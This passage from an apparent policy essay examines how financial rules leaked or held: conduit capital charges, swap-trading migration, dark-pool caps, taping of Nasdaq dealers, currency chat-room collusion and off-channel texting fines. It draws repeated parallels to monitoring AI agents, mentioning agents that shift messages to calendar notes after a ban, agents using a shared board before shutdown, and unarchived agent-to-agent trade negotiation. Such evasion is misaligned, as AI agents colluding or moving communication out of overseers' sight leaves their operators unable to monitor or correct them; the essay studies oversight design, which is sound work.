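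The 60 per cent is the share of nonbanks' growth that regulation explains, which differs from leakage, the share of lost bank lending that moves to nonbanks. Suppose new rules cut bank lending by $100 billion, and nonbanks lend $30 billion more as a result and another $20 billion more because they have better websites. Regulation then explains 60 per cent of nonbanks' growth ($30 billion of $50 billion), but leakage is 30 per cent ($30 billion of $100 billion).

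These lenders depended on the government instead of a bank. They sold almost all their mortgages, mostly with backing from federal agencies or from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies under government control. Relying on these sales also limited which lending they could take over. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that nonbanks replaced banks in mortgages that were easy to sell, but much less in those that lenders had to keep and fund themselves. Nonbanks usually can't hold a loan for 30 years because they lack the deposits that let a bank do so.

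### When the risk really does leave the bank

Large corporate loans give a different picture of where risk ends up. Several lenders often share one loan, and any of them can later sell its part. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) used a confidential federal register that tracked who owned each part of these loans from 1993 to 2014.

The register made it possible to compare banks that held parts of the same loan in the same year. Banks with less capital sold more of the loan, and nonbanks bought much of what they sold. The loan's quality couldn't explain the difference, because a loan that was going bad would tempt every bank to sell. When the banks' capital was lower by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, nonbanks held 3.25 percentage points more of the loan, compared with an average share of about 23 per cent. The pattern also held when surprises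 in the US version of Basel III, a set of international capital rules agreed after the crisis, left some banks unexpectedly short of capital.

Unlike transfers to conduits, these were real sales to unaffiliated buyers, and the sellers gave no guarantee that would bring the loans back. The sales served one aim of capital rules, which is to stop thinly capitalised banks from carrying so much risk. But some buyers had fragile funding. In 2008, companies whose loans depended on such buyers found it harder to renew those loans, whose prices fell further. Irani and colleagues don't claim that nonbanks did more harm than good overall, since nonbanks may also have made loans cheaper in normal times.

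Banks can also stay exposed by lending to the firms that replace them. In March 2013, US regulators issued guidance that discouraged banks from making some leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. According to Irani and colleagues, a 2018 study by Kim, Plosser and Santos found that nonbanks moved into this market and may have funded the loans by borrowing from banks. A bank that stopped lending to an indebted company but lent to the company's new lender could still lose money if the company failed. The new lender's own money would absorb the first losses, so the bank would be safer than before, but its supervisor might no longer see that it was exposed to the company.

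Two of the regulators withdrew the guidance on 5 December 2025. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that they called it overly restrictive and acknowledged that it had helped move leveraged lending from banks to nonbanks outside their oversight. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) adds that the Federal Reserve had not yet withdrawn its own version, and that it was unclear whether the guidance had ever been legally binding. If banks now regain the business, the guidance was probably still holding them back. If they don't, the nonbanks may be keeping customers that the guidance helped them win, much as money market funds survived the end of caps on savings rates.

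### What the $257 trillion includes

The most widely quoted figure for finance outside banks comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators from the major economies. FSB (2025) put the sector at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51 per cent of the world's financial assets. It grew by 9.4 per cent that year, twice as fast as banks. The data cover 29 jurisdictions that produce more than 90 per cent of global output.

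That total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, and most of it is not shadow banking as defined here. When share prices rise, a pension fund that holds shares grows even if it makes no loans and avoids no rules. The FSB links the year's growth partly to rising asset prices.

It also publishes a narrower measure of activities that could create bank-like risks. Investment Executive's *Shadow banks outrunning banks’ growth* puts this measure at $76.3 trillion, or 15.4 per cent of financial assets, up from 14.5 per cent a year earlier. That is about 30 per cent of the broad total and closer to what people usually mean by shadow banking. The measure covers bank-like activity outside the banks without separating out the part that bank rules pushed there.

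Regulators know much less about some parts of the sector than others. The FSB found severe gaps in their data on private credit, which consists mainly of loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Those funds would now hold some of the leveraged loans that banks stopped making after 2013.

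## Which regulatory perimeters held, and which were circumvented?

Regulators have written very different rules for much the same activity, and some worked far better than others. To tell which ones worked, it is more useful to check whether the risk or behaviour that worried regulators changed than to count violations. In 2018, for example, the European Union banned small trades in dark pools for hundreds of stocks. Those trades stopped, but most of the measured shift in trading went to other venues that also revealed little.

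### Spain charged conduits like loans

Most regulators required little or no capital when a bank gave a conduit a liquidity guarantee. But in the early 2000s, Spain's bank regulator required the full 8 per cent, as if the loans were still on the bank's books. The regulator was reportedly worried about a housing boom and wanted to stop banks from adding to their exposure through conduits.

Acharya and Schnabl (2010), in *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?*, described each country's rules and counted the short-term debt of its conduits in January 2007:

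| Sponsor's country | Capital charge under a liquidity guarantee, compared with loans on the bank's books | Conduit debt |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None at first, then a tenth from 2004 | $489 billion |
| Germany | None at first, then a fifth as banks adopted new rules in 2006 and 2007 | $204 billion |
| United Kingdom | None at first, then a fifth for most banks from 2007 | $196 billion |
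| Spain | The same | None, except through a British subsidiary |
| Portugal | The same, according to industry publications | None found |

Including conduits in the accounts doesn't seem to have discouraged banks from using them. Some large British and German banks had adopted international accounting standards that brought conduits onto their published balance sheets, but regulators still left those assets out of the capital calculation, and the banks kept their conduits. Spain had similar accounting rules but also required its banks to hold capital against the assets.

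Only two countries imposed the full capital charge, though, and regulators that strict may have discouraged conduits in other ways. The British subsidiary in the table, Abbey National, belonged to the Spanish bank Santander. Acharya and Schnabl couldn't establish whether Spain required capital for Abbey National's conduits. If it didn't, the Spanish rule applied only within Spain.

In 2004, Canada's regulator imposed a capital charge on ordinary liquidity guarantees but exempted those that paid out only in a "general market disruption". Most Canadian conduits switched to the exempt kind. Moody's and S&P thought these guarantees too weak to protect investors and stopped rating Canadian conduits, but a local agency kept rating them.

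When the conduits struggled to sell new debt in 2007, some banks paid, either because they thought they had to or to protect the conduits' business. Others refused, arguing that the crisis was not a general market disruption. Their conduits defaulted, and investors such as Canadian money market funds lost heavily. In a narrow sense the capital rule was correct for the banks that refused, because they had passed on the risk, but nobody had tested the meaning of the promise that investors had bought.

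### How a small note moved a large conduit

FIN 46, the accounting rule that followed Enron's collapse, required a vehicle's "primary beneficiary" to include the vehicle on its own balance sheet. The Federal Reserve (2004) quoted the definition for banks: the party that absorbs a majority of the vehicle's expected losses, receives a majority of its expected residual returns, or both.

This sounds as if it should catch the sponsoring bank. But an expected loss is an average, and small, frequent losses can make up most of it. Take a hypothetical conduit with $10 billion of loans that loses $8 million in 99 years out of 100, and $200 million in the other year. Its expected annual loss is

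(0.99 × $8 million) + (0.01 × $200 million) = $9.92 million

Suppose the bank sells an investor a note that absorbs the first $8 million of losses in any year. The investor bears about 81 per cent of the expected loss, so the investor is the primary beneficiary and the whole $10 billion goes on the investor's balance sheet. In the bad year, the investor loses only $8 million, while the bank loses $192 million.

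Banks adopted this method within months. The magazine CFO reported in 2003 that HSBC, Citigroup, Mellon and two other banks had restructured at least some of their conduits with these "expected loss" notes. Mellon had trouble calculating an expected loss because its $1.2 billion of conduit assets had not come close to a loss in 12 years. Its staff assumed that every downgraded asset would default, then simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses. Even so, the figure its auditors accepted was less than 0.1 per cent of the assets.

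The notes were much cheaper than holding full capital. In CFO's illustration, the buyer of an $8 million note earns 25 per cent a year, which would cost the hypothetical bank $2 million a year. If regulators had required full capital for the conduit, the bank would have needed $800 million. If that capital cost five percentage points more than short-term debt, the extra cost would have been $40 million a year.

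Some banks considered another way around the rule that, like the notes, depended on the word "majority". If three or more banks merged their conduits into a joint venture, perhaps none would bear a majority of the losses, and none would have to put the conduits on its books. CFO reported that the idea was complicated and exposed each bank to its competitors' customers.

### Looking past the legal form

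FAS 167, which replaced this test in 2010, has no such threshold. The FDIC's *Reporting Guidance for the Optional Transition Mechanism for Risk-Based Capital* (2010) explains that a bank must put a vehicle on its balance sheet if the bank both has the power to direct the vehicle's most significant activities and is exposed to losses or benefits that could be significant to the vehicle.

Selling the $8 million note would no longer help the hypothetical bank, because the bank still runs the conduit and a possible loss of $192 million is hard to call insignificant, however unlikely. This approach leaves more room for argument, though, since accountants have to judge what counts as power and what counts as significant.

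*The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval and Sale* (Dou, Ryan and Xie, 2018) estimates that FAS 167 and a companion rule brought $811 billion onto US banks' balance sheets, or 5.6 per cent of all banks' assets. Conduits held only about a tenth of that sum. Most of the rest was credit card debt, held in vehicles that the old rules had usually exempted.

US regulators also decided to count the newly visible assets when they calculated required capital, which ended the exclusion for conduits. Together, the new accounting rule and this decision cut the affected banks' main capital ratio by about one percentage point. Without the regulators' decision, US banks might have ended up much like British banks before 2007, which included conduits in their accounts but held no extra capital against them.

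Banks then reduced what they had to hold in another way, by selling more of their mortgages. Dou and colleagues studied mortgage applications at 973 banks, 33 of which had to bring vehicles onto their books. For a bank whose vehicles equalled a tenth of its assets, mortgages on the balance sheet fell by 3.15 per cent of assets. Selling more loans explains 2.6 percentage points of that fall and approving fewer explains the other 0.55.

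Many of the buyers were outside bank regulation (the researchers count the government-sponsored mortgage companies as outside it). But unlike the earlier transfers to conduits, these sales mostly moved the risk along with the loans. The rule came just after a financial crisis that changed mortgage lending anyway, so the crisis could explain the pattern instead. To check this, the researchers repeated the test as if the rule had started in 2008, and the pattern disappeared.

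Banks also had less to gain from circumventing FAS 167's new definition than from circumventing FIN 46, because many investors had stopped buying conduit debt in 2007.

China's 2018 rules on asset management applied a similar idea to longer chains of investments. A Chinese bank could sell savers an investment product, put the money into a second firm's product, and have that firm lend to a borrower the bank wasn't supposed to finance. Different regulators oversaw different links in the chain, so each might see only an ordinary investment. The rules required regulators to trace the chain to the final investor and the underlying asset. They also limited how many products could be nested inside one another and barred firms from promising to cover investors' losses.

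Shadow credit in China shrank in the years that followed. But the government had already begun a broader campaign against risky debt, and the rules changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell from the decline how much looking through the layers achieved by itself.

### The same swap rule held in dollars and leaked in euros

Firms can also avoid a rule by doing the same business in another country. An interest rate swap is a contract in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Dealer banks used to arrange most swaps privately. From February 2014, US rules required any "US person" to trade the most common kinds on open electronic platforms, even with a foreign party. A customer who asked for a price there had to ask at least two dealers, and later at least three.

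*Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2020) examined a London clearing house's records from before and after the change. Trades between US and non-US dealers fell from 20 per cent to 5 per cent of daily volume in euro swaps. Dealers with desks in several countries accounted for the whole decline. They had moved most of their euro trading with other dealers to desks outside the United States, mainly in Europe.

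The definition of a US person covered foreign firms whose obligations a US person guaranteed, so an American bank had a reason to withdraw its guarantee from a London affiliate. The affiliate could keep the same traders and offer the same swaps, but if it failed, its trading partners could no longer claim payment from the American parent. The clearing records show where dealers traded, but not how much of the move depended on dropping guarantees.

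Dollar swaps did not move, although the same rule covered them. US persons dominated that market, and a dealer that left would have lost access to most of its trading partners. Most euro swap trading was already in Europe, so dealers gave up little by shifting the rest. The cost of complying was similar in the two markets, but the cost of moving (M in the earlier migration condition) and the value of staying (V) were much higher for dollar swaps.

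The platforms also benefited customers. Prices for the affected dollar swaps became 12 to 19 per cent less dispersed relative to those for euro swaps. Benos and colleagues estimate that this saved investors $3 million to $6 million a day, and they attribute it to stronger competition between dealers. Dealers couldn't easily refuse to trade with a newcomer on a platform, and the researchers suggest that they moved their euro business to keep newcomers out. Trades between dealers and their clients showed no similar shift.

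The pattern is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. Still, comparing two currencies under one rule is more informative than comparing Spain with Germany, because far fewer other things differ.

### When other countries apply your rule

Governments can close a gap like this by adopting similar rules, as the European Union did for swap platforms in January 2018. The Basel III capital rules require countries to match each other's rules in one case. When lending grows dangerously fast, a country can make banks hold extra capital, called the countercyclical buffer. Under an arrangement called reciprocity, regulators in other member countries must then apply the same rate to their own banks' loans in that country, up to 2.5 per cent. They can choose whether to match any amount above that.

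Each bank's buffer is an average of the national rates, weighted by where its borrowers are:

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Here b₁ is the rate in the first country and w₁ is the share of the bank's relevant risk-adjusted lending there. Suppose a German bank does half of this lending in Germany, where the rate is 1 per cent, a quarter in Britain at 2 per cent, and a quarter in countries with no buffer. The bank's buffer is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + 0, or 1 per cent. If Britain raises its rate, the German bank needs more capital for its British loans, just as a British bank does.

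Reciprocity addresses the kind of leak that Aiyar and colleagues estimated at about a third in London, because a higher buffer would also apply to the branches of foreign banks. It would not apply to a fund that lends to British companies without being a bank. Reciprocity also doesn't cover requirements that a regulator sets for individual banks. The London study examined those requirements, so its one-third figure gives only a rough idea of how much leakage reciprocity might prevent. For reciprocity to work, the home regulator also has to know where its banks' borrowers are and be willing to enforce a limit that another country chose.

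### Capping the dark pools

A dark pool is a trading venue that doesn't show buy and sell orders before a trade happens. Big investors like dark pools because a large visible order can move the price against them. But if too much trading is hidden, prices on public exchanges may become less reliable.

The European Union responded by capping trades made under two exemptions from the usual duty to publish orders. A venue that handled more than 4 per cent of a share's trading this way over 12 months had to stop for six months. If all venues together exceeded 8 per cent, they all had to stop. Large block trades didn't count and could continue.

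The limit on single venues was easy to get around, since an investor could send the order to another dark pool. The joint limit was a more serious obstacle. On 12 March 2018, it led to the suspension of small dark trades in 736 companies' shares. Johann, Putnins and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Dark Trading*, estimated where the trading went:

| Venue | What others can see before a trade | Gain in market share, in percentage points |
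|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading on public exchanges | Orders and prices | About 1 |
| Periodic auctions | Likely price and volume, usually for less than a second | 1.3 |
| Dealers trading from their own holdings | Price quotes for small amounts | 0.8 |
| Dark venues for large blocks | Nothing | 0.6 |

Public exchanges therefore received only about 27 per cent of the gains, and even that is uncertain. One method compared suspended shares with similar ones that could still trade in the dark, and another compared shares just above and below the 8 per cent limit. Both put the exchanges' gain at around one point, but only the first estimate was statistically significant.

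Reporting errors had kept 24 shares off the March list, and their trading changed much less than that of the suspended shares. When regulators corrected the data and suspended these shares in April, their trading also shifted towards periodic auctions and dealers. The study is a preliminary working paper, but this pattern makes it harder to attribute the shifts to a wider change in the market.

Firms that ran trading venues had years to prepare because the EU adopted the law in 2014. Some opened new venues for large blocks, and periodic auctions became more common. The law counted these auctions as transparent, even though they could start whenever an order arrived and end almost at once. They gave a patient investor much of what a dark pool had offered.

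Not all of this was avoidance, because regulators had deliberately exempted large blocks, and an auction that shows a likely price for half a second is more transparent than a dark pool. But the caps were meant to improve public prices, and Johann and colleagues found that trading costs changed little and prices became slightly less efficient.

The purchasing firm would have a similar problem if it closed its agents' shared document but still let them write notes in calendar entries. Traffic in the document would fall to zero, and the firm might conclude that the ban had worked.

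The European Union has since replaced the two caps with one. *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, announced the first results for October 2025. The new limit is 7 per cent of a share's EU trading over 12 months, and suspensions last three months instead of six. The change removes the limit on single venues, which was the easier one for investors to avoid. But the new cap still counts only trades under the exemption for venues that copy their prices from elsewhere, so it doesn't address the shift to periodic auctions.

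### Should rules follow the firm or the activity?

Entity-based rules apply to a kind of firm, such as a bank, while activity-based rules apply to anyone who engages in a kind of conduct, such as making long-term loans with short-term money.

In *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the economist Gustavo Pessoa argues for more activity-based oversight. He says stricter rules after 2008 made banks safer, but some of the risk moved to investment funds and other firms that bank supervisors see less clearly. A fund takes no deposits, but it can face something like a bank run if its investors want their money back or its lenders demand more collateral. It may then have to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices and can hurt the banks that lend to it. Rules that apply only to banks don't cover this risk.

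Activity-based rules also remove the advantage that causes Goodhart's boundary problem, because a bank and a finance company that make the same loan face the same charge.

Firms fail as a whole, however, so somebody has to add up everything a firm does, and this is the main reason to keep entity-based rules. A bank's losses on conduits use up the same capital that protects its depositors from losses on mortgages. A regulator who reviewed each guarantee separately could approve every one and still miss that the bank had promised far more than it could pay, as Germany's Sachsen Landesbank had by 2007.

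An entity-based regulator also has more leverage, because a bank that breaks the rules risks losing a valuable licence. Pessoa accepts that banks are special because they take deposits, run payments and can draw on public support. He doesn't want to regulate every fund like a bank. His first priorities are better data on the links between banks and other firms, broader stress tests, and faster information sharing among regulators. These would help supervisors notice a problem, but British and German banks' conduits already appeared in published accounts before 2007, and nobody made the banks hold capital against them.

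Firms typically get around an entity-based rule by moving the business to an affiliate or competitor that the rule doesn't cover, and around an activity-based rule by redesigning the product. The US swap rule combined the two approaches by covering certain contracts when certain people traded them. For euro swaps, dealers avoided the rule by changing who did the trading. The dark pool caps applied to a type of trade regardless of which company ran the venue, and venues avoided them by creating a slightly different type.

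Political pressure can open further gaps. In Di Lucido and colleagues' history of American banking, banks facing competition from firms outside the perimeter ask for looser rules or for restrictions on those firms. Lawmakers tend to expand the perimeter after a scandal or crisis, but they often let existing firms keep their old treatment. Di Lucido and colleagues argue that this has left the perimeter broader than ever but arguably easier to cross.

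### What the successful rules had in common

Spain's rules and FAS 167 covered the risk a bank kept, whatever legal form it took. A Spanish bank could still set up a conduit, but doing so saved it no capital. Reciprocity is meant to work the same way across borders. Under the US rule on dollar swaps, dealers still had a reason to leave, but they would have had to give up their market.

The rules that firms circumvented had close substitutes just outside them. FIN 46 treated a bank that bore 51 per cent of expected losses very differently from one that bore 49 per cent. Canada exempted a guarantee that looked much like the ordinary kind, and the dark pool caps didn't cover periodic auctions. Spain's rule held because it charged the same 8 per cent on both sides of the line. It was as precise as FIN 46's majority threshold, so precision doesn't necessarily make a rule weak.

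This explanation rests on a small number of cases, few of which are clean experiments. The studies of swaps and dark pools have reasonable comparison groups, but the evidence from Spain comes from one country's choice, and too much changed at once in China to separate the effects. It is also easier to identify a close substitute after firms have used it than to predict which one they will choose.

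Whether a rule succeeded can also depend on its purpose. Banks responded to FAS 167 partly by selling mortgages outright to less regulated buyers. That was a success if the goal was to stop banks from carrying hidden risk, but less so if the goal was to reduce risky lending in the economy as a whole, because much of the risk had only moved to the buyers.

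## What did recording traders' conversations achieve?

Regulators have also tried to monitor traders' conversations, the closest parallel in finance to auditing AI agents' messages. Recordings gave investigators strong evidence against Nasdaq stock dealers in the 1990s and currency traders in the 2010s, but only after years of misconduct. It is much less clear that recording prevents collusion, or that it drove bankers onto WhatsApp.

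### The Nasdaq dealers were already on tape

A Nasdaq dealer, or market maker, quotes one price at which it will buy a stock and a higher one at which it will sell. In July 1996, the Justice Department accused 24 large dealers of keeping the gap between the market's best buying and selling prices artificially wide. Its investigation had begun two years earlier, after an academic study of dealers' quotes suggested collusion. The department alleged that dealers had an understanding to change their quotes on many stocks in steps of 25 cents rather than 12.5.

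They enforced this understanding by telephone. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms With Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996) describes traders promptly calling anyone who used the smaller step and telling them to correct it. A trader who persisted might be told, "You're spoiling it for everybody."

Some firms routinely taped their traders' calls, and investigators listened to about 4,500 hours of those tapes. In one conversation, a trader's assistant wished it were always possible to quote a better price. Another replied, "you'd give that wish up in a second to keep the spread".

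The tapes helped the department build its case, but recording hadn't stopped the calls. Better records alone might not have helped either. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, found that the dealers' own supervisory body, the NASD, knew of facts pointing to the pricing practice and the harassment by the summer of 1990 but took no appropriate action.

### A small sample with a reader

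The settlement introduced monitoring of traders' conversations. Under its terms, set out in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), each firm had to record at least 3.5 per cent of its trader hours (the number of traders multiplied by the hours the market is open), up to 70 hours a week. A compliance officer or trained staff had to listen to everything recorded. With Nasdaq open 32.5 hours a week, a desk of 20 traders would have 650 trader hours and need about 23 hours of recordings.

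Traders knew about the recording system but not when it was running. If the compliance officer heard a possible violation, the firm had ten business days to send the tape to the department. Government lawyers could also arrive unannounced and listen to live calls out of the traders' sight, or order a firm to secretly tape a particular trader.

Randomly sampling 3.5 per cent of calls works much better against a long-running scheme than against a single deal. The sample is probably too small to matter for one call, but the dealers had to keep reinforcing their understanding. Suppose a trader makes one call a day to scold a rival, and each call has an independent 3.5 per cent chance of being sampled. By the same arithmetic as for the purchasing firm's messages, the chance that someone hears at least one is about 51 per cent after 20 trading days and 94 per cent after 80.

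The recording was also fairly cheap. The department expected the 24 firms to record a total of 35,000 to 40,000 hours a year and to need about 30 full-time staff. The sampling didn't delay calls. In terms of the earlier condition for migration, it raised p while adding almost nothing to C.

The settlement did not ban dealers from calling each other, since they often had a legitimate reason to. A trader could still tell a rival what they would pay for a stock if the two were exploring a trade. The ban on price-fixing and harassment applied however traders communicated, but the taping covered only the desk telephones they used for Nasdaq business. Traders could therefore break the ban without being recorded by calling from somewhere else.

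Junius Peake, a finance professor, objected that dealers could still punish a rival for narrowing the gap, for instance by refusing to trade with it. He wanted Nasdaq to display quotes anonymously so nobody would know whom to punish. In its November reply to public comments, also published as *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the department answered that the firms it had sued had no power to redesign the market. It conceded that retaliation could take many forms, but called the terms, including the taping, "a significant deterrent".

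That was a prediction, because the taping had not started. The largest measured improvement also came too early for taping to have caused it. In a sample of 224 heavily traded stocks, the average gap between the best buying and selling prices fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996, four months before the settlement. Bad publicity, private lawsuits and the investigation are better explanations. Taping may have helped keep the dealers from returning to their old habits, but all 24 firms were under the same order, so there was no untaped group among them for comparison.

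The department also had to make a concession to get the tapes. Investors suing the dealers for damages could not use them, and firms could erase them after 30 days unless they had found a possible violation. The investors objected, but the department replied that the tapes wouldn't exist without the settlement, and that it had accepted the limit in return for the taping. An operator that avoids keeping logs for fear of lawsuits might accept a similar deal, but people its agents had harmed would then be unable to use the logs in their own lawsuits. The taping requirement lasted five years, and the department could release a firm from it after two.

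### Currency traders in the chat rooms

The currency traders typed their conversations. Many of their clients wanted to trade at a "fix", a benchmark exchange rate calculated from trades in a short window each day. A bank would agree to sell a client euros at whatever the fix turned out to be, then buy the euros itself. If it bought €200 million at an average of $1.2500 and the fix was $1.2502, it made $40,000.

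A trader who knew what rival banks had to buy or sell could better predict the fix, and several traders acting together could move it. On one day, Citi had net orders to buy €200 million at a fix set by the European Central Bank. Its traders used chat rooms to coordinate with traders elsewhere and increased the total to €542 million, which gave them more power to push the rate higher.

In November 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citi, HSBC, JPMorgan, RBS and UBS a total of $1.7 billion for failing to control their currency businesses. Orrick's *Financial Conduct Authority Announces Fines Against Banks For Foreign Exchange Practices* (2014) reports that traders had used online chats to disclose clients' orders and the banks' own pricing. A US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, released some of the transcripts, according to ITV's *US regulator releases transcripts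 from Forex 'fix' chatrooms* (2014). Unlike a suspicious movement in exchange rates, such logs can show intent.

Bdaily (2014) reports that the failings lasted almost six years, from January 2008 to October 2013. People at the banks may still have seen some of the messages during that time. At Barclays, which the FCA fined £284 million in 2015, some managers responsible for the trading desk knew of the misconduct or took part in it, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines Barclays record £284m*. The bank had relied mainly on that desk to spot its own risks.

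Barclays also had a specific warning in March 2012, when it learned that some currency staff had shared information that let people outside the bank identify a client's trades, according to the FCA (2015). By the end of June, it had also paid a penalty over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. OpenAI's staff similarly saw agents using the first Artifactory board weeks before anyone shut it down, although those staff had no share in the proceeds.

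### Why collude where the bank keeps a log?

The simplest explanation is that traders expected no consequences, since for years little happened to the people in these chats. When a manager is in the chat, a trader may even take the log as a sign that the conversation is acceptable.

Chat rooms also made it easy for traders to coordinate. Traders had only minutes to compare orders before a fix, and everyone in a room could read the same message at once. Members could see who was keeping to an arrangement. In one exchange, traders wondered whether another trader would protect them as they protected each other. A private phone would have been safer, but conversations would have been slower and one-to-one, so the group would have lost some of these advantages.

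These explanations are inferred from the circumstances, not taken from the traders' own accounts. Some traders may not have thought they were doing anything wrong, since sharing market gossip with rivals was part of the job. The Nasdaq firms had taught new traders that using the smaller price step was unethical. Traders who think they have nothing to hide have no reason to change channels, even under close monitoring.

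### One large room or many small ones

Banks then restricted chat rooms. RBS banned unmonitored chats with rivals in 2012, and Barclays made similar changes, according to a 2013 news story carried by the Sundiata Post. In 2013, Citi banned rooms with traders from several banks but still let its traders message one other bank at a time. JPMorgan was considering moving such conversations to one-to-one phone calls.

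Citi's rule kept a channel open for ordinary business while making group coordination harder. Six traders at six banks can share one room, but they need 15 one-to-one conversations for everyone to talk directly with everyone else. They could still pass messages along a chain, though each link would take time and add another person who might reveal the scheme.

JPMorgan's idea of replacing chat rooms with phone calls might have reduced the number of people in a conversation, but it might also have made what they said harder to check. Compliance staff can search typed messages for a client's name in seconds, whereas they have to record a phone call and then transcribe it or play it back.

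### WhatsApp and the missing records

Starting in December 2021, US regulators fined banks because business messages were missing from their archives. Staff, including supervisors, had discussed business by text message and on apps such as WhatsApp, often on personal phones. The industry calls this "off-channel" communication.

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or themselves) to keep business communications for three years. Investment advisers have to keep theirs for five. If a banker discusses a deal on a personal phone that the bank doesn't archive, the bank breaks the rule, even if the message is harmless. The SEC also charged firms with failing to supervise the staff involved.

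JPMorgan was the first firm fined, for $200 million. In 2022, 16 firms paid $1.1 billion in total, according to Finance Magnates. Seward & Kissel report that a later group of 26 firms admitted the facts and paid $392.75 million in total. Three of the 26 had reported themselves and paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million each. The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million, though the gap may partly reflect the size of the firms or of their violations.

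The SEC (2026) reports that it brought 95 such actions from fiscal year 2022 on, with penalties of $2.3 billion. Finance Magnates puts the combined total for the SEC and the CFTC at over $2 billion, but that minimum is too low to be useful, since the SEC's reported penalties alone exceed it.

### Did recording drive the talk elsewhere?

The order of these episodes is consistent with staff moving to WhatsApp to escape monitoring after banks began watching their chat rooms, but it doesn't prove it. At least one case does involve an allegation of deliberate concealment. Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026) describes the SEC's claim that representatives of a firm called Arete recommended an oil and gas investment without disclosing what they earned from it, and used text messages to help conceal the scheme. The investment turned out to be a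 fraud.

But bankers had other reasons to text, one being that their clients did. The investment adviser Tom Balcom told The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?* that clients often think texting is fine even after his firm has told them otherwise. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to the SEC from Wall Street's main trade association, argues that firms have to use the channels their clients use. Balcom and SIFMA both have an interest in looser rules, and neither is a banker explaining their own messages. Still, people also text in businesses that don't have to keep records, so texting alone is poor evidence of evasion.

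Some messages went unarchived by accident. One firm's phone company mistakenly enabled texting on about 1,700 phones that the firm hadn't approved for it, and some 330,000 messages never reached the archive, according to IQ-EQ's *Roundup SEC's off-channel communication enforcement continues*. The firm had a system for approving and archiving texts but hadn't tested whether it worked.

It is also unclear how much of this talk was ever archived. SIFMA points out that the record-keeping rules originally left out spoken conversation, and that many texts replace what would once have been quick phone calls. If a banker used to call a client on an unrecorded line and now sends a text, the conversation has moved from one unarchived channel to another. The text may even leave more evidence, because it stays on both phones.

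The penalties don't establish whether the messages were innocent, because the SEC only had to show that records were missing. Its current leadership says that the 95 actions, along with 13 others about crypto firms and securities dealers, identified no direct harm to investors. That is weak evidence of innocence, because nobody can check messages that no longer exist and the statement comes from officials arguing that their predecessors were wrong to bring the cases.

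A better test would compare similar desks before and after one of them came under closer monitoring, and count business messages on personal phones at both. Without such a comparison, the off-channel cases show that a great deal of business talk took place outside the archives, but not that people moved it there because they were being recorded.

### A ban with no usable alternative

Whatever the cause, a written ban didn't keep business conversations in the archive. Suppose a client texts a broker to ask whether to sell some shares before the market closes. If the firm has no archived texting service, the broker can either ask the client to send an email, and perhaps miss the close, or break the ban by texting back. The ban is therefore hardest to follow when a quick answer matters most.

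An archived texting service would remove most of that burden, provided the firm checks that it works. The Nasdaq settlement avoided the problem altogether by letting traders keep their usual telephones. This gave honest traders much less reason to move their calls to other phones, but nobody measured how many calls moved, so we can't conclude that fewer did.

SIFMA complains that the SEC gave firms no credit for honest efforts to prevent and catch off-channel messages. If that is right, a firm that built a good texting service and missed a few messages had little legal advantage over one that just issued a ban. Firms that reported themselves got lower fines, but while rewarding candour after a failure is useful, it doesn't give staff a better tool.

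### The SEC changes its mind

Under Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in 2025, the commission turned away from these cases. He argued that record-keeping cases had used resources out of proportion to any harm to investors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025), although fines continued at a slower pace. Holland & Knight (2025) report that the SEC did not reopen old settlements, despite petitions from several firms. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, has kept its focus on the issue (Sullivan, *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, 2026).

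The rule may also change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that two record-keeping proposals were on the SEC's agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", which determines what brokers have to keep. Neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

The industry's best argument is that firms now keep far more than anyone can use. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports a small, informal survey in which large firms each kept 28 million communications on a typical weekday. At the pace of the purchasing firm's compliance officer, one such firm would need about 29,000 people to read them all and about 1,000 to read a 3.5 per cent sample, so software has to do most of the sorting. In the same survey, 44 per cent of firms said they had never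 permanently deleted messages they knew they didn't have to keep. Firms face heavy fines for missing records but no comparable penalty for leaving records unread, so they have good reason to store everything and review little of it.

SIFMA's proposed fix would create a different gap. It wants the SEC to exempt from its retention rule everything that people type into AI tools and everything the tools produce, on the grounds that these aren't communications between people. It would also exempt text that people enter in shared documents. Firms would still have to supervise their staff and could choose to keep more. But if two brokers' AI agents negotiated a trade, the rule would not require either firm to keep the agents' messages, even though both firms would have to keep the emails for three years if the brokers had negotiated the same trade themselves by email.

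## Did disclosure duties expose hidden activity or relocate it?

Unlike a record-keeping rule, which leaves messages inside the firm, a disclosure duty makes someone send information to an outsider, such as a tax office or the public. Offshore tax evasion is the best-measured case, because banks report how much money foreigners deposit even when they keep the depositors' names secret. When rich countries forced tax havens to share information in 2009, most of the hidden money stayed where it was, and much of what moved went to another haven.

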